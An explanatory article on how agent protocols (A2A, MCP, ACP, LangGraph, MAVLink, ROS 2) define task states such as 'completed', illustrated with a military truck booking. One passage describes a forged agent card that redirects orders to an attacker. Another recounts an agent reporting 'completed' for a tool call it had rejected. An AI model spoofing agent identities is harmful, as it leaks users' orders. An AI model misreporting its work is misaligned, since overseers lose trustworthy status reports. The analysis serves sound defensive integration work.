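Version 1.0 added an operation that lists the tasks a caller is allowed to see, with the most recently updated first. Ghumare notes that, previously, a client that lost its task identifiers lost the work. The planning agent can now search for a truck task created around the time of its failed call before it repeats the order. The list leaves out artifacts unless the caller asks for them, so a duty officer's dashboard that uses the default would show a completed task that has a booking reference the same way as one that has nothing.

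A server must stream events in the order it generated them, and everyone following the same task must receive the same events in the same order. Someone who reconnects gets the task's current state first, but may have missed a status message sent while they were disconnected.

The tasking side can also register web addresses, called webhooks, to receive updates. The performing side must try to deliver each update to a webhook at least once, and the same update may arrive twice. The tasking side therefore has to make its response safe to repeat. If the headquarters assigns an escort whenever it receives a "completed" notice, a repeated notice could tie up two escorts for one truck.

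An update may also never arrive. The performing side may stop trying to deliver it after several failures, and a server that keeps its webhook registrations in memory loses them when it restarts. A lack of updates therefore doesn't show that the task is still running. An integrator who uses webhooks should also look up the task from time to time, particularly as a deadline approaches.

The headquarters' server must answer each notice with a success code. The code shows the contractor's agent that the server has received the notice, but not that anyone at headquarters has read it.

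### Asking an agent to stop

Suppose the field site finds a local source of water at 2100, and the headquarters asks the contractor's agent to cancel the truck. The agent has to try, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. The task may already have finished, or it may be too far along for the agent to stop.

A2A has no state for a cancellation in progress. The reply to a cancellation request contains the updated task, but if its state is still "working", the headquarters can't tell whether the agent is about to stop or will keep working. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for an earlier set of definitions, tells callers to expect no more updates after a supported cancellation succeeds. A dropped connection also stops updates, so an integrator should not treat silence as confirmation.

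The headquarters can safely repeat a request to cancel, because repeated requests have the same effect as one. But the second reply may be hard to interpret. If the server has canceled the task and deleted the record, it may reply that it can't find the task. It should give the same reply to a caller who isn't allowed to see the task, because a different reply would help an outsider discover which tasks exist. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the headquarters unsure whether the truck has stopped, and calling the dispatcher would be a faster way to find out than sending another request.

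If the agent has already reported "completed", the server must refuse the cancellation with an error. That error could badly mislead the headquarters about the truck, because the contractor's agent ends its task when the booking goes through at 2140, hours before the truck leaves. At 2200 the truck is still easy to stop, but A2A offers no way to cancel the task that ordered it. The headquarters would have to send a new task asking the agent to cancel the booking.

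### Where "completed" comes from in the code

Ghumare's guide, which the Agentic AI Foundation publishes, prints the part of a sample server that handles a request. It is a shortened version of the project's own "hello world" program, and it does the following:

1. It finds the current task or creates one from the incoming message, and sends it to the tasking side.
2. It sends the state "working" with the text "Processing...".
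3. It passes the text of the message to the agent function and waits for the function to return.
4. It attaches whatever text the function returned as an artifact named "result".
5. It sends the state "completed" with the text "Done!".

The code does not examine the text between the third and fifth steps. If the function returns "Sorry, I could not find a truck for that date", the program attaches the apology as the result and reports "completed". A planning agent that reads only the state will mark the water as arranged.

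This is a demonstration, and a developer building a booking service would be expected to add checks. But new developers will see this pattern first, and it produces well-formed A2A output. If the agent function crashes, the program never reaches the line that sends "completed", and the a2akit toolkit marks the task "failed" instead. A developer who relies on this behavior will catch crashes but miss an agent that runs normally and gives the wrong answer.

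In the sample, ordinary code around the language model, often called a wrapper, sets the "completed" state by a fixed rule, without relying on the model's judgment. A developer could instead let the model decide. For example, the a2akit toolkit has separate functions to complete, fail or reject a task and to request input, and the model could choose which of them to call.

| What sets "completed" | What the state then shows | How it can mislead |
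|---|---|---|
| Wrapper code, when the agent function returns | The program ran to the end | The output may be an apology or a wrong answer |
| The language model, by its own choice | The model judged that the work was done | The model may be wrong, and may judge the same case differently next time |
| Wrapper code, after a test | The test passed | The test may be too weak |

A state that the wrapper sets is predictable, so an integrator who has read the code knows exactly what it means, even if it means little. A model that sets the state itself can notice that an answer is an apology and report "failed", which the sample code can't do. But a model that has misread the order will apply the same mistake when it judges its own work. For the truck, a good test would be for the wrapper to look up the booking reference in the trucking company's system before reporting "completed".

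The tasking side can't tell these designs apart, because the status has no field for how the program reached the state. The headquarters has to ask the contractor which design it uses. It should ask again after each software update, since a developer could switch designs without changing anything the planning agent receives.

### What the tasking side can't see, and what a signature covers

Under the principle of opaque execution, agents don't show each other their plans, memory or tools, so the headquarters has to ask. The principle also lets a trucking company replace the model behind its agent without breaking the connection.

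The same principle leaves a military user without the evidence that would show whether a report is true. The record of the booking call might settle the question, but it is inside the contractor's system. This opacity is only a default, however. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, describes a protocol that connects agents without requiring their owners to share how those agents work. Owners can still choose to share this information, and a military contract could require a supplier to hand over its booking records.

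A2A does offer cryptographic protection for one part of the exchange, the agent card. This is a public file in which an agent's owner states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Anyone who tampers with the card can redirect work. Ghumare describes an attack, reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address. The planning agent would then send its truck order, with the time and place of the delivery, to the attacker.

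To prevent this, the agent's owner can sign the card. The owner's software rewrites the card in a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same sequence of characters, and then calculates a signature from it with a private key. The tasking side puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the web address.

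Signing the card is optional, and a valid signature shows only that the card hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. The headquarters has to decide separately whether the key belongs to its contractor and whether to trust that contractor with the work. The signature also doesn't show that the card's claims are true. The agent's owner writes the list of skills, which Google Cloud's reference describes as things that the agent is "likely to succeed at".

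The card's signature also doesn't cover what the agent later reports. In Google Cloud's reference, the card has a signatures field, but the status, task and artifact don't. Production systems must encrypt their connections, and the tasking side should check the server's certificate. This gives the planning agent good reason to believe that a "completed" came from the contractor's server, but it protects only that connection. If the planning agent forwards the status to the escort commander, the commander has no signature to check and must trust both the contractor's agent, which reported the state, and the planning agent, which passed it on.

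## What do task states mean when a model calls a tool?

The contractor's agent receives the truck request over A2A but books the truck by calling an MCP tool. MCP's task states resemble A2A's, and two of them changed meaning between November 2025 and July 2026. If the booking tool finds no truck and returns an error report, the current rules require the server to mark the task "completed".

### An ordinary tool call has no states

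Many MCP tool calls never become tasks, and the client waits for one reply. The messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which every request gets either a result or an error.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification on ordinary calls, sets out how a server should answer. Suppose the contractor's agent calls a tool named book_truck. If the booking goes through, the server returns a result with the confirmation and a field named isError set to false. If no truck is free, the server still returns a result, but isError is true and the text explains the problem. If the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a JSON-RPC error instead of a result, which the specification calls a protocol error.

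The two kinds of error differ mainly in who can fix them. A client should show the model any result with isError set to true, because the model may be able to correct its request and try again. In the specification's example, the result's text states that the departure date must be in the future and gives the current date. A client may also show the model a protocol error, but the model is less likely to recover from it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the project's TypeScript library, goes further, calling a protocol error one "the model never sees".

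Older servers may classify errors differently. The June 2025 specification treated "invalid arguments" as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool error. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal to clear this up, the ambiguity led to inconsistent implementations.

The tool's developer decides when to set isError. A tool that returns an apology without setting it will appear to have succeeded, like the sample A2A server. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing an output schema, which lists the fields a result must contain. The server must follow the schema, and the client should check the result against it. If the schema requires a booking reference, this check would reject the apology but not an invented reference.

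An ordinary call can also pause for more input. The server returns a result of the type "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the input attached. The repeated request carries everything the server needs, so the server doesn't have to keep a record of the first attempt, and there is no task to look up between the two calls.

### Five states under two sets of rules

MCP introduced tasks on November 25, 2025, as an experimental part of the core protocol. The July 28, 2026 release moved them into an optional extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the maintainers announced the release candidate that May, they explained that production use had shown tasks needed a substantial redesign (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Extensions have their own version schedule, so the date of the core release doesn't determine which task rules a server follows. In the accepted design proposal,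 *Tasks Extension*, Chang and McCaffrey (2026) expect tasks to return to the core once the extension is stable and widely used.

Both versions have the same five states:

| State | Meaning in November 2025 | Meaning in July 2026 | Closest military reply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | The server is processing the request | The same | None |
| input_required | The server needs something from the client | The same, and the status includes the questions | None |
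| completed | The request succeeded and results are available | The call produced a result, which may be an error report | Have complied or cannot comply, depending on the result |
| failed | The request did not succeed, or the tool returned an error report | A JSON-RPC error ended the call | None |
| cancelled | The client's cancellation took effect before completion | The same, but the server need not honor a cancellation | None |

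The extension still defines "completed" as a request that "completed successfully", although this means that the request succeeded, not necessarily the job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview page instead describes an operation that "finished". MCP spells "cancelled" with two l's and A2A spells it with one, so a program that compares the words letter by letter will treat them as different states.

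The two versions differ in who decides to create a task. In 2025, the client asked for one by adding a field to its request. Now the client declares that it can handle tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to create one. The contractor's agent must therefore be ready for either an immediate booking confirmation or a task identifier. If it hasn't declared support, the server must not send it a task.

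Because MCP has no "submitted" state, a request waiting in a queue may also appear as "working". According to Model Context Protocol, the project's C# library creates the task record first, then runs the developer's ordinary validation checks in the background. The client can therefore see "working" for a request that is about to fail those checks. Permission checks can run earlier, in which case an unauthorized call never creates a task.

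Every MCP task must carry the times it was created and last updated, whereas A2A makes the timestamp optional. An unchanged update time doesn't show that a job has stalled, because a healthy job can also leave it unchanged. In a trace that Vaswani prints, a demonstration server takes about 30 seconds to write a report, and the update time stays the same as the creation time until the task completes.

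The 2025 version let a server send progress notifications throughout a task. The 2026 extension doesn't support them, so a client can read about progress only in a line of text in the status. The server may leave that line out or repeat the same words at every check.

The same word has different meanings in logs from the two periods. An integrator can tell which rules applied from the field names. A 2025 record uses "ttl" for its lifetime and "pollInterval" for its polling interval, while a 2026 record uses "ttlMs" and "pollIntervalMs".

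If one side has the new C# library and the other has the old one, neither can create a task for the other, and the client gets an ordinary tool result. A twenty-minute booking would then hold the connection open the whole time, which brings back the timeouts that tasks were meant to prevent.

### One refused booking, reported in two ways

Suppose book_truck runs as a task because a human dispatcher has to look for a vehicle. After fifteen minutes the dispatcher finds none, and the tool returns a result with isError set to true and the text "No vehicle available before 0600".

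Under the 2025 rules, the server moves the task to "failed". Model Context Protocol's *Enum McpTaskStatus*, a reference page for the older C# library, confirms that "failed" includes tool results with isError set to true. The client sees the state, then requests the result separately and reads the explanation.

Under the 2026 rules, the server must move the same task to "completed". The client gets the state and the result together, with isError inside the result. The server must not use "failed" here, because the tool returned a result and no protocol error occurred.

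| What happens to the booking | Ordinary call | Task in 2025 | Task in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool books a truck | Result, isError false | completed | completed |
| The tool finds no truck and sets isError | Result, isError true | failed | completed |
| The tool finds no truck and returns an apology without setting isError | Result, isError false | completed | completed |
| A JSON-RPC error ends the call | Error, no result | failed | failed |

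A dashboard that counts "completed" tasks as successes would now mislead its users. Suppose the contractor's server handles ten booking tasks in a night. The tool books six trucks, finds no vehicle for three requests and hits a JSON-RPC error on the last. In 2025 the dashboard would have shown six completed and four failed. In 2026 it would show nine completed and one failed, although the tool still booked only six trucks.

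The same mistake can carry over from the MCP tool call to the A2A task. If the contractor's software passes the whole result to its language model, the model will probably report "No vehicle available" to the headquarters. If the software copies only the MCP state into the A2A task, the planning agent will receive "completed" and mark the water as arranged.

Integrators can avoid this by reading isError before they treat a completed task as a success. In Vaswani's trace, the result of the finished report has no isError field, so the software has to treat a missing field as false. Checking isError is especially important with the C# library's automatic polling. The library throws an exception, which interrupts the program, if a task ends as "failed" or "cancelled", but it returns a refused booking as an ordinary result. A program that treats the lack of an exception as success will miss the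 refusal.

The two kinds of error are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the definitions. The extension's example of a "failed" task is one in which a service refuses further requests because the caller has sent too many. However, *Tools* lists failures of outside services among the errors that belong in a result. Two developers could both follow these pages and write booking tools that report the same refusal differently, one as "failed" and the other as "completed".

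### Why the designers reversed the rule

Chang and McCaffrey explain several of their changes at length, but for this one they say only that it keeps a "strong separation" between protocol-level faults and other faults. The rest of the design suggests they wanted this because looking up a finished task now returns what the ordinary call would have returned. An ordinary call that finds no truck gets a valid JSON-RPC result, so the task that wraps it completes with the same result. A client can then use the same code for tasks and ordinary calls, and library developers can hide the polling from programs that only want the final answer.

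This arrangement also suits a language model, because the error text is more useful to it than the state. If the agent requested a pickup time that had already passed, it can use the error text to send a corrected request. The arrangement makes "failed" more specific too, so an operator who sees it knows to check the server or the connection rather than the supply of trucks. As with A2A, though, "failed" doesn't show whether the tool had already booked a truck.

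The 2025 rule was better for a person who sees only the state. The client could still fetch the same error report, and everyone else could see from the state that the booking had gone wrong. The designers gave up that warning for consistency. Their choice is reasonable for software that always opens the result, but many military status displays have room for only a colored square and one word.

### Canceling a tool call

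Suppose the headquarters cancels its order at 2100, while the dispatcher is still looking for a truck, and the contractor's agent asks the server to cancel the booking task. As with A2A, the server may be unable to stop the work, but it reports this differently under the two versions of MCP.

Under the 2025 Model Context Protocol rules, when a server receives a cancel request, it should try to stop the work and must mark the task "cancelled" before it replies. The task must stay "cancelled" even if the work runs to the end. If the dispatcher never gets the message and books a truck at 2110, the task will still be marked "cancelled" when the truck arrives at the depot. The server may also delete a canceled task immediately, along with any booking reference that would have helped someone stop the driver.

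In the 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, the server replies with an empty result and is "only obligated to acknowledge the request". The server decides whether and when to stop the work. The task may remain "working" for a while, and may end as "completed" if the dispatcher finishes first. In that case, the headquarters would at least see that a truck is coming and have its booking reference.

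Chang and McCaffrey argue that the old reply implied more than the server could know. In many systems a separate program does the work, and it may not have received the cancellation when the server replies. They describe the cancellation request as a signal, and a client has to look up the task to find out what happened. In Vaswani's demonstration, the reply to the cancellation is empty, and a later check shows "cancelled", with an update time about ten seconds after the task was created.

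A "cancelled" state can still be wrong under the new rules. The C# library marks the task "cancelled" first and then signals the tool to stop, but the tool will carry on unless its developer has written code that responds to the signal. The library also doesn't let a task leave a terminal state, so that a late cancellation can't overwrite a finished result. The same rule means that a booking that goes through after the cancellation can't change "cancelled" to "completed". The headquarters could therefore get the same false record that the 2025 rules allowed.

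The extension lets the client delete its records of a task as soon as it sends a cancellation, without checking the task's status again. This is harmless when the task is writing a report that nobody needs anymore. When the task involves a truck, the contractor's agent should keep the task's identifier, continue checking until the task reaches a terminal state, and then still ask the dispatcher.

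The 2026 extension also drops a useful error that the 2025 version required servers to return when asked to cancel a task that had already ended. The C# library leaves a finished task unchanged when a cancellation arrives. If the agent tries at 2200 to cancel a booking that went through at 2140, it could get an empty acknowledgment and would have to look up the task to learn that the cancellation came too late.

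### The identifier as a receipt

The extension's strongest guarantee is that, when a task begins, a server may not return the task's identifier until a lookup of that identifier would succeed. A server that spreads its records over several machines must therefore wait until the new record can be looked up before it replies.

Chang and McCaffrey introduced this requirement in 2026. Without it, a client whose first lookup failed could not tell whether the server had lost the task or was still creating it, so the client would have to keep retrying the lookup. The rule can delay the first reply from a large distributed system, but the designers accepted the delay because the rule makes clients simpler to write. They didn't extend the rule to answers and cancellations, where the client can keep checking the task whatever happens.

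The client can test this guarantee by looking up the identifier of each new task. A successful lookup is good evidence that the server received the request and recorded a task for it. The record may still contain the wrong delivery address, and the client can't tell from the status because it doesn't repeat the values the agent sent.

The extension calls such a task "durably created" because a lookup can find it, whether or not the record would survive a crash. The project also describes tasks as resilient to crashes, but this refers to crashes of the client. As with A2A, a server that keeps its tasks in memory loses them when it restarts, even if a lookup found them earlier. The C# library includes an in-memory store for development and testing. Its documentation tells developers to write their own store for production, which must save each task so that a different process or machine can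 find it immediately.

Before relying on a supplier, an integrator can test whether a task survives a server restart. The supplier creates a task and restarts the server, and the integrator then looks the task up from another machine. Without the restart, the lookup could succeed even if the task was held only in the server's memory.

The guarantee also doesn't help if the reply with the identifier gets lost, because the client then can't find the lasting record the server created. In 2025, some MCP servers could list a caller's tasks, but the new version removes this operation because MCP no longer has sessions, and a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which caller. A2A 1.0, by contrast, added a list operation. Removing it from MCP protects each customer's tasks from other customers, but a contractor's agent that loses a reply must either wait for a truck it can't track or risk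 booking a second one. To avoid this, an integrator could give each order its own number and have the booking tool refuse duplicates.

### No state for accepting or refusing

MCP has no "accepted" state and, unlike A2A, no "rejected" state. A new task shows that the server intends to process the call, which is a smaller commitment than a dispatcher's promise to deliver water by 0600.

The extension lets a server ask questions through the ordinary pause-and-repeat exchange before it creates a task, for example to decide whether to go ahead. If book_truck asks about the size of the load and the delivery time and then returns a task, it has probably checked that the job is possible. However, the status doesn't show whether the server asked to decide whether to go ahead or only to fill in an empty field.

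A refusal is harder to see. A dispatcher who reads the order and declines it has in effect replied "cannot comply". In MCP, the tool would normally return the refusal as a result with isError set to true. Under the 2026 rules, the task is then "completed", so a display that shows only states would show the refusal the same way as a successful booking. An integrator connecting MCP to a military system should translate the result, not the state, and may need to agree on wording with the tool's developer so that software can distinguish "declined" from "tried and failed".

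### Answers that the server may ignore

When an MCP task moves to "input_required", the server must include every question it needs answered. A2A makes such a message optional, so MCP gives the tasking side better evidence of what the performing side is missing. Each question has a label that the server may not reuse during the task, so an answer about the pickup gate can't be matched to a later question about the delivery gate.

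In the old version, the client had to request the task's final result to receive questions, and that request stayed open until the whole job was done. Chang and McCaffrey call this a "blocking trap". Now the client reads the questions when it checks the task and sends its answers in a separate update.

The server acknowledges an update with an empty result, which it may send before the task's status changes. It should ignore any answer to a question that is no longer open, perhaps because the server has replaced it. The contractor's agent might answer "north gate" just after the server has withdrawn the question, and get the same empty acknowledgment it would have received if the server had used the answer.

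Checking the task again doesn't always show whether the server used the answer. If the question is still listed after several checks, the server hasn't processed the answer. If the question has gone, the server may have used the answer or dropped the question. The agent can be sure only when a later result depends on the answer, such as a booking confirmation that names the north gate. Developers of tools for military use could have the server repeat each answer in the status text, which would give the tasking side a simple readback.

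The designers left the reply empty so that a client can safely repeat a check on the task. In earlier drafts, a client could send answers while checking the task, so repeating a check after a dropped connection might have submitted the same answers twice. Using separate requests avoids this but adds one exchange to each round of questions.

A server can also leave a task at "input_required" after the client has answered everything. By default, the C# library stops waiting after 60 consecutive checks with no new question, tries to cancel the task and throws an exception. With a check every second, that takes about a minute. A dispatcher who needs five minutes to read an answer could trigger this timeout by mistake, and the cancellation might not stop the booking.

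### When the record expires

Each MCP task has a lifetime, counted from its creation, after which the server may discard the record. The server can make the lifetime unlimited or change it while the task runs. In 2025 the client could request a lifetime, though the server could override it. The server in Vaswani's demonstration allows five minutes, which is enough for a 30-second report but not for a dispatcher who may take an hour to find a truck.

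Under the 2026 rules, a server may mark a task "failed" at any point after its lifetime ends and delete it at any time after that. Since a terminal state doesn't change, only tasks that are still open should be marked this way. "Failed" can therefore also mean that a task's time ran out, which is hard to reconcile with the strict definition. The dispatcher may still be on the phone, or may have just booked the truck, when the server marks the task "failed".

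After the server deletes the record, a lookup returns an error. In the extension's examples, the errors for a task the server can't find and a task that has expired have different messages but the same code. A duty officer who checks at 0500 on a booking from the previous evening may therefore learn only that there is no such task. The error would be the same whether the tool had booked a truck, found none or never finished searching.

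The tasking side can protect itself by comparing the lifetime with the expected length of the job as soon as it receives the identifier. It should check again each time it looks the task up, because the server may have shortened the lifetime. When the task ends, it should save the full result and record when it read it. The 2025 rules advised both sides to log task events, but the security advice in the 2026 extension doesn't repeat this. If investigators later ask why no water arrived, the headquarters' own log may be the only surviving record of what the booking tool reported.

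## How do other agent frameworks and robot protocols define their states?

The contractor's agent may exchange A2A states with the headquarters and MCP states with its booking tool while running on software that defines a third set. Someone has to write code to translate states between these systems, and a familiar label in the translated output may have had a different meaning in the original system.

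### What counts as success

OpenAI lets developers start a long model response in the background and check its status later. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an agent as a series of steps that a developer arranged in advance, and each execution is a run. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors and other programs that people use to direct them. MAVLink is a message protocol for drones. ROS 2, a collection of software libraries for robots, treats a long job, such as driving to a loading bay, as an action with a goal.

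| System | Success state | What it means | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI background response | completed | The model has finished generating its response | OpenAI's service |
| LangGraph run | success | The run completed successfully | The server that runs the agent |
| Agent Client Protocol, whole turn | None (the nearest is end_turn) | The model finished responding without asking for more tools | The agent program |
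| Agent Client Protocol, one tool call | completed | The tool call completed successfully | The agent program |
| MAVLink command | accepted | The vehicle accepted and executed the command | The vehicle's control software |
| ROS 2 action goal | succeeded | The robot achieved the goal | The robot's control software |

"ACP" can mean either IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which is now part of A2A, or the Agent Client Protocol, which is still in active development. An integrator who finds "ACP" in a supplier's documents should ask which one the supplier means.

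### When the response ends before the work does

OpenAI's *Class ResponseStatus*, a reference page for Java developers, defines a response's status as the status of "the response generation". If the contractor's agent prompts a model to find a truck and the model writes that none is available, the response is "completed". The response is also "completed" if the model ends it with a request for the developer's program to call a function such as book_truck, even though the program has not yet started the booking.

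LangGraph's "success" has a similar weakness. LangChain's *RunStatus* defines it as a run that "completed successfully", but doesn't specify how to test for success. A run can reach its last step without an error and still produce an apology, as with the sample A2A server.

Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol avoids the problem by having no success state for a whole turn, which is everything the agent does in response to one message. The protocol's *Prompt Turn* instead requires the agent to give a reason for stopping. "end_turn" means the model finished responding without requesting more tools. An agent can send it whether it has fixed a bug or given up, but a reader is less likely to mistake it for a claim that the code works.

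The other stop reasons are more specific. The agent reports "refusal" if it won't continue and "cancelled" if the client stopped the turn, and two other reasons indicate that it reached a limit on text or on requests to the model. OpenAI's "incomplete" similarly marks a response that stopped early, and LangGraph's "timeout" marks a run that exceeded its time limit. A2A has no separate state for work that reached a time or text limit, so a developer would probably report it as "failed".

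These distinctions help only if the receiving program uses them. In OpenAI's sample code for looking up a background response, the C# version stops with an error unless the final status is "completed", while the Python version prints the final status and whatever output exists. A developer who adapted the Python version and kept only the output could pass an incomplete answer to the headquarters.

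The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) uses "completed" for individual tool calls and defines it as success, but an agent can send the wrong status. A reply in *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a bug in which Cursor's agent reported "completed" instead of "failed" for a tool call that it had rejected internally. Cursor also never sent the permission request, so the user had no chance to approve the call and then saw that it had apparently succeeded.

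### Waiting, running and stopping

OpenAI separates "queued" from "in_progress", and LangGraph separates "pending" from "running", but MCP may show a waiting request as "working". A separate label for waiting requests lets the tasking side see that work has not begun, though it doesn't show whether the work will begin.

In September 2026, forum user smartspecs reported in *Responses API background mode* (2026) that OpenAI had accepted some background requests but never run them, so they stayed "queued". A reply confirmed an outage, said that OpenAI had fixed it, and advised users to create new requests to replace any still stuck. That advice is reasonable when the task is writing a report, but if the task is booking a truck, the headquarters would first want to be sure that the old request could not start later and order a second one.

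"In progress" can be just as uninformative. *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, another 2026 forum post, describes requests that kept this status for over half an hour, though the same prompt took at most two or three minutes in OpenAI's test page. One user's account doesn't show how often this happens, but a planning agent could have the same problem and would need its own time limit.

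OpenAI keeps the data from a background response for only about ten minutes if the customer has a zero data retention agreement, which a military user might well want. A planning agent that checked every fifteen minutes could miss the result.

In version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, the reply to a user's message arrives when the turn ends. Version 2 requires the agent to reply once it has inserted the message into the conversation. Receiving, queuing or numbering the message is not enough. This makes the reply a better receipt than A2A's "submitted", though it still doesn't show that the agent has understood the message. The protocol's maintainers published a draft of version 2 on July 20, 2026, and later moved it to a preview stage, in which developers can use it but details may still change.

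A client that loses this reply can't determine whether the agent inserted the message. Version 2 therefore lets the client attach a key to each message. If the client resends the message with the same key, and the agent still recognizes the key, the agent returns the original message's identifier without repeating the work. This works only if the client attached the key the first time it sent the message.

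Version 2 also has an "idle" state, which could easily mislead someone watching a display. An idle agent has no work in the foreground, but a program it started may still be running in the background. Cancelling the session stops the foreground work but leaves listed background work running. If the agent were using a background program to contact trucking companies, the calls could continue after the display showed "idle" and "cancelled".

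Cancellation is also a problem in the other systems. Under version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, the client should mark unfinished tool calls "cancelled" as soon as it asks the agent to stop. The tasking side therefore sets that status before the performing side has responded. The agent confirms that it has stopped only when it ends the turn with the "cancelled" stop reason.

A terminal state may later change. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a post on a Microsoft help forum, Jha (2025) described canceling a background response within a second of starting it. The first lookup showed "cancelled", and a lookup a few minutes later showed "completed". If the same thing happened with an agent that books trucks, the headquarters might stop checking after the first lookup and never learn that the work had continued.

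### Command acknowledgments from a drone

Suppose the headquarters sends a small drone to look at the road before the truck leaves. The operator's ground station sends a takeoff command over MAVLink, and the drone replies with a COMMAND_ACK message. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, this reply confirms that the command arrived and gives its result. If no reply comes, the ground station must automatically resend the command.

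MAVLink reports the result of a command as success, failure or in progress. The reply may also include progress information and the reason for a failure. The value for success is ACCEPTED, which means the drone has accepted the command and executed it. This combines two military replies, WILCO and "have complied", which a crew might send an hour apart. For a takeoff, an autopilot may reply ACCEPTED once it has started the climb, when the drone is only a meter above the ground. The operator has to watch the altitude to learn whether the drone reached the right height.

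MAVLink's refusals are more useful than A2A's. The drone can report that it rejects a command for now, denies it outright, doesn't support it, or tried it and failed. A drone waiting for a satellite position might temporarily reject a takeoff command, and the ground station could try again in a minute. An A2A agent would have to explain this in the text that accompanies "rejected".

The acknowledgment doesn't identify which request it answers. XMAVLink's *Common.Message.CommandAck*, which documents the message for a third-party software library, lists fields for the type of command, the result and the progress, but none for a request number. If the ground station sends two commands of the same type in quick succession, it may be unable to match a reply to the right one. Automatic resending creates a related risk. Although repeating a takeoff command does no harm to a drone that is already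 flying, repeating a command to release a package could drop another one.

### Where the readings come from

Control software often sets these states from measurements. An autopilot may mark a route point as reached by comparing the drone's estimated position with the point's coordinates. This test is narrow, but it gives the same result whenever the readings are the same, while a language model that judges its own work can judge the same work differently each time.

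The readings can still be wrong. If an enemy transmitter imitates satellite navigation signals, the drone may report that it has arrived while it is over a different road. The operator's map will show the same wrong position. A drone that measures height by air pressure can also misreport its height by several meters after the weather changes.

ROS 2 keeps acceptance separate from success. Suppose a program sends a pallet-moving robot at the depot a goal, such as driving to loading bay 3. Before the robot moves, its software replies that it accepts or rejects the goal. An accepted goal can then be "accepted", "executing" or "canceling", and it ends as "succeeded", "aborted" or "canceled". A2A has no equivalent of "canceling", which shows that a cancellation is under way.

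A robot's acceptance of a goal may mean very little. ROS 2's Python library accepts every goal unless the developer adds a check, so a robot with a flat battery could accept a trip across the depot.

The same library is stricter about success. The developer's code has to mark a goal as succeeded explicitly, and if it finishes without doing so, the library treats the goal as aborted by the robot. The sample A2A server treats an unmarked task as completed, so a developer who copies it and forgets to mark the outcome will produce false successes. The same oversight in ROS 2 will tend to produce false failures, which someone is likely to investigate.

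A robot's software can mark a goal as succeeded based on a wrong estimate of the robot's position. The depot robot might compare its surroundings with a stored map and report success when it estimates that it is within 25 centimeters of bay 3. If bays 3 and 4 look alike to its sensors, it may stop at bay 4 and report success there. If it measures distance by counting wheel turns, wheels slipping on a wet floor could also make its estimate wrong.

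Even an accurate "succeeded" applies only to the goal that the robot received. A robot told to drive to a bay can get there and report "succeeded" even if its pallet fell off on a ramp. If the language-model agent that set this goal then reported the task "load the water" as "completed", it would wrongly indicate that the water had been loaded.

### What translation loses

Two systems rarely have the same set of states, so a translator sometimes has no exact equivalent. It can refuse to translate, or it can choose the nearest state and lose some of the meaning. For example, version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol lets an agent clear a tool's name, which a version 1 update can't express. According to the version 2 migration guide, a strict translator must reject the update, while a deliberately lossy one may leave the change out. The maintainers recommend supporting both versions side by side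 and using one per connection, which avoids much of the need to translate.

Matching states by name is no safer. An interrupted A2A task is paused, whereas LangGraph's "interrupted" means that someone or something stopped the run. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, uses "interrupt" for a run that has paused for a person's input. If the contractor's agent ran on LangGraph and its developer mapped "interrupted" to "input required", the headquarters might wait all night for a question from a run that had ended.

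AG-UI and the Agent Client Protocol also handle missing information differently. If an older program reports that a run has finished but doesn't give the outcome, AG-UI treats the run as completed normally. Under version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, a client that sees "idle" without a recognized stop reason must not infer success or failure. AG-UI's rule keeps older programs working, but the Agent Client Protocol's rule suits a military display better because an operator who sees "unknown" has a reason to ask what happened.

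### Corti's three kinds of failure

Corti, which runs A2A agents, offers both a JSON-RPC interface and a REST interface (a common style of web interface) to the same tasks. According to Corti's documentation, the JSON-RPC interface shows all of the A2A states that Corti uses, but the REST interface reports both "rejected" and "auth required" as "failed", with a text message that describes the problem.

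According to Ghumare, the A2A specification requires these interfaces to be functionally equivalent, so that a client can choose between them for practical reasons. Corti's mapping does not meet this requirement, because the states a client can see depend on which interface it uses.

The mapping combines three situations under "failed". Corti rejects a task when the customer has too few credits or has set up the agent incorrectly. It uses "auth required" when a connection to an outside tool needs a login, and pauses the task until someone logs in. "Failed" means the task broke down. Rejected and failed tasks are over, but a paused one can resume. Because Corti's documentation lists "failed" as a terminal state, a REST client has good reason to treat a paused task as over.

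Suppose the contractor's agent runs on a server with this mapping, and the planning agent uses the REST interface. The planning agent retries a failed task every ten minutes, up to three times, and then alerts the duty officer. It sends the truck order at 2100.

If the contractor's account is out of credits, the server refuses the order at 2100, 2110, 2120 and 2130. By 2130 the headquarters has lost half an hour, and a fifth attempt would also fail. The contractor needs to add credits, or the headquarters needs another supplier. A planning agent that could see the "rejected" state might have raised the alert at 2100.

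A missing login is more dangerous. Each attempt creates a task that pauses at the same point, so by 2130 four tasks are waiting for a login, though all four were reported as "failed". The planning agent had no apparent reason to cancel the earlier ones, because their reported state meant that they had ended. The duty officer calls the contractor, and someone logs in to the booking system at 2200. All four tasks could then resume and book a truck each. The right response at 2100 was to provide the login and leave the first task alone.

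The retry rule suits only failures caused by a breakdown. If the server crashed before it reached the booking system, the retry at 2110 will probably succeed. But before retrying, the planning agent should check whether the failed task had already booked a truck.

The status message might prevent these mistakes, but the planning agent would have to interpret a sentence that Corti could reword at any time. Using the JSON-RPC interface is simpler because it returns a different state for each of the three situations.

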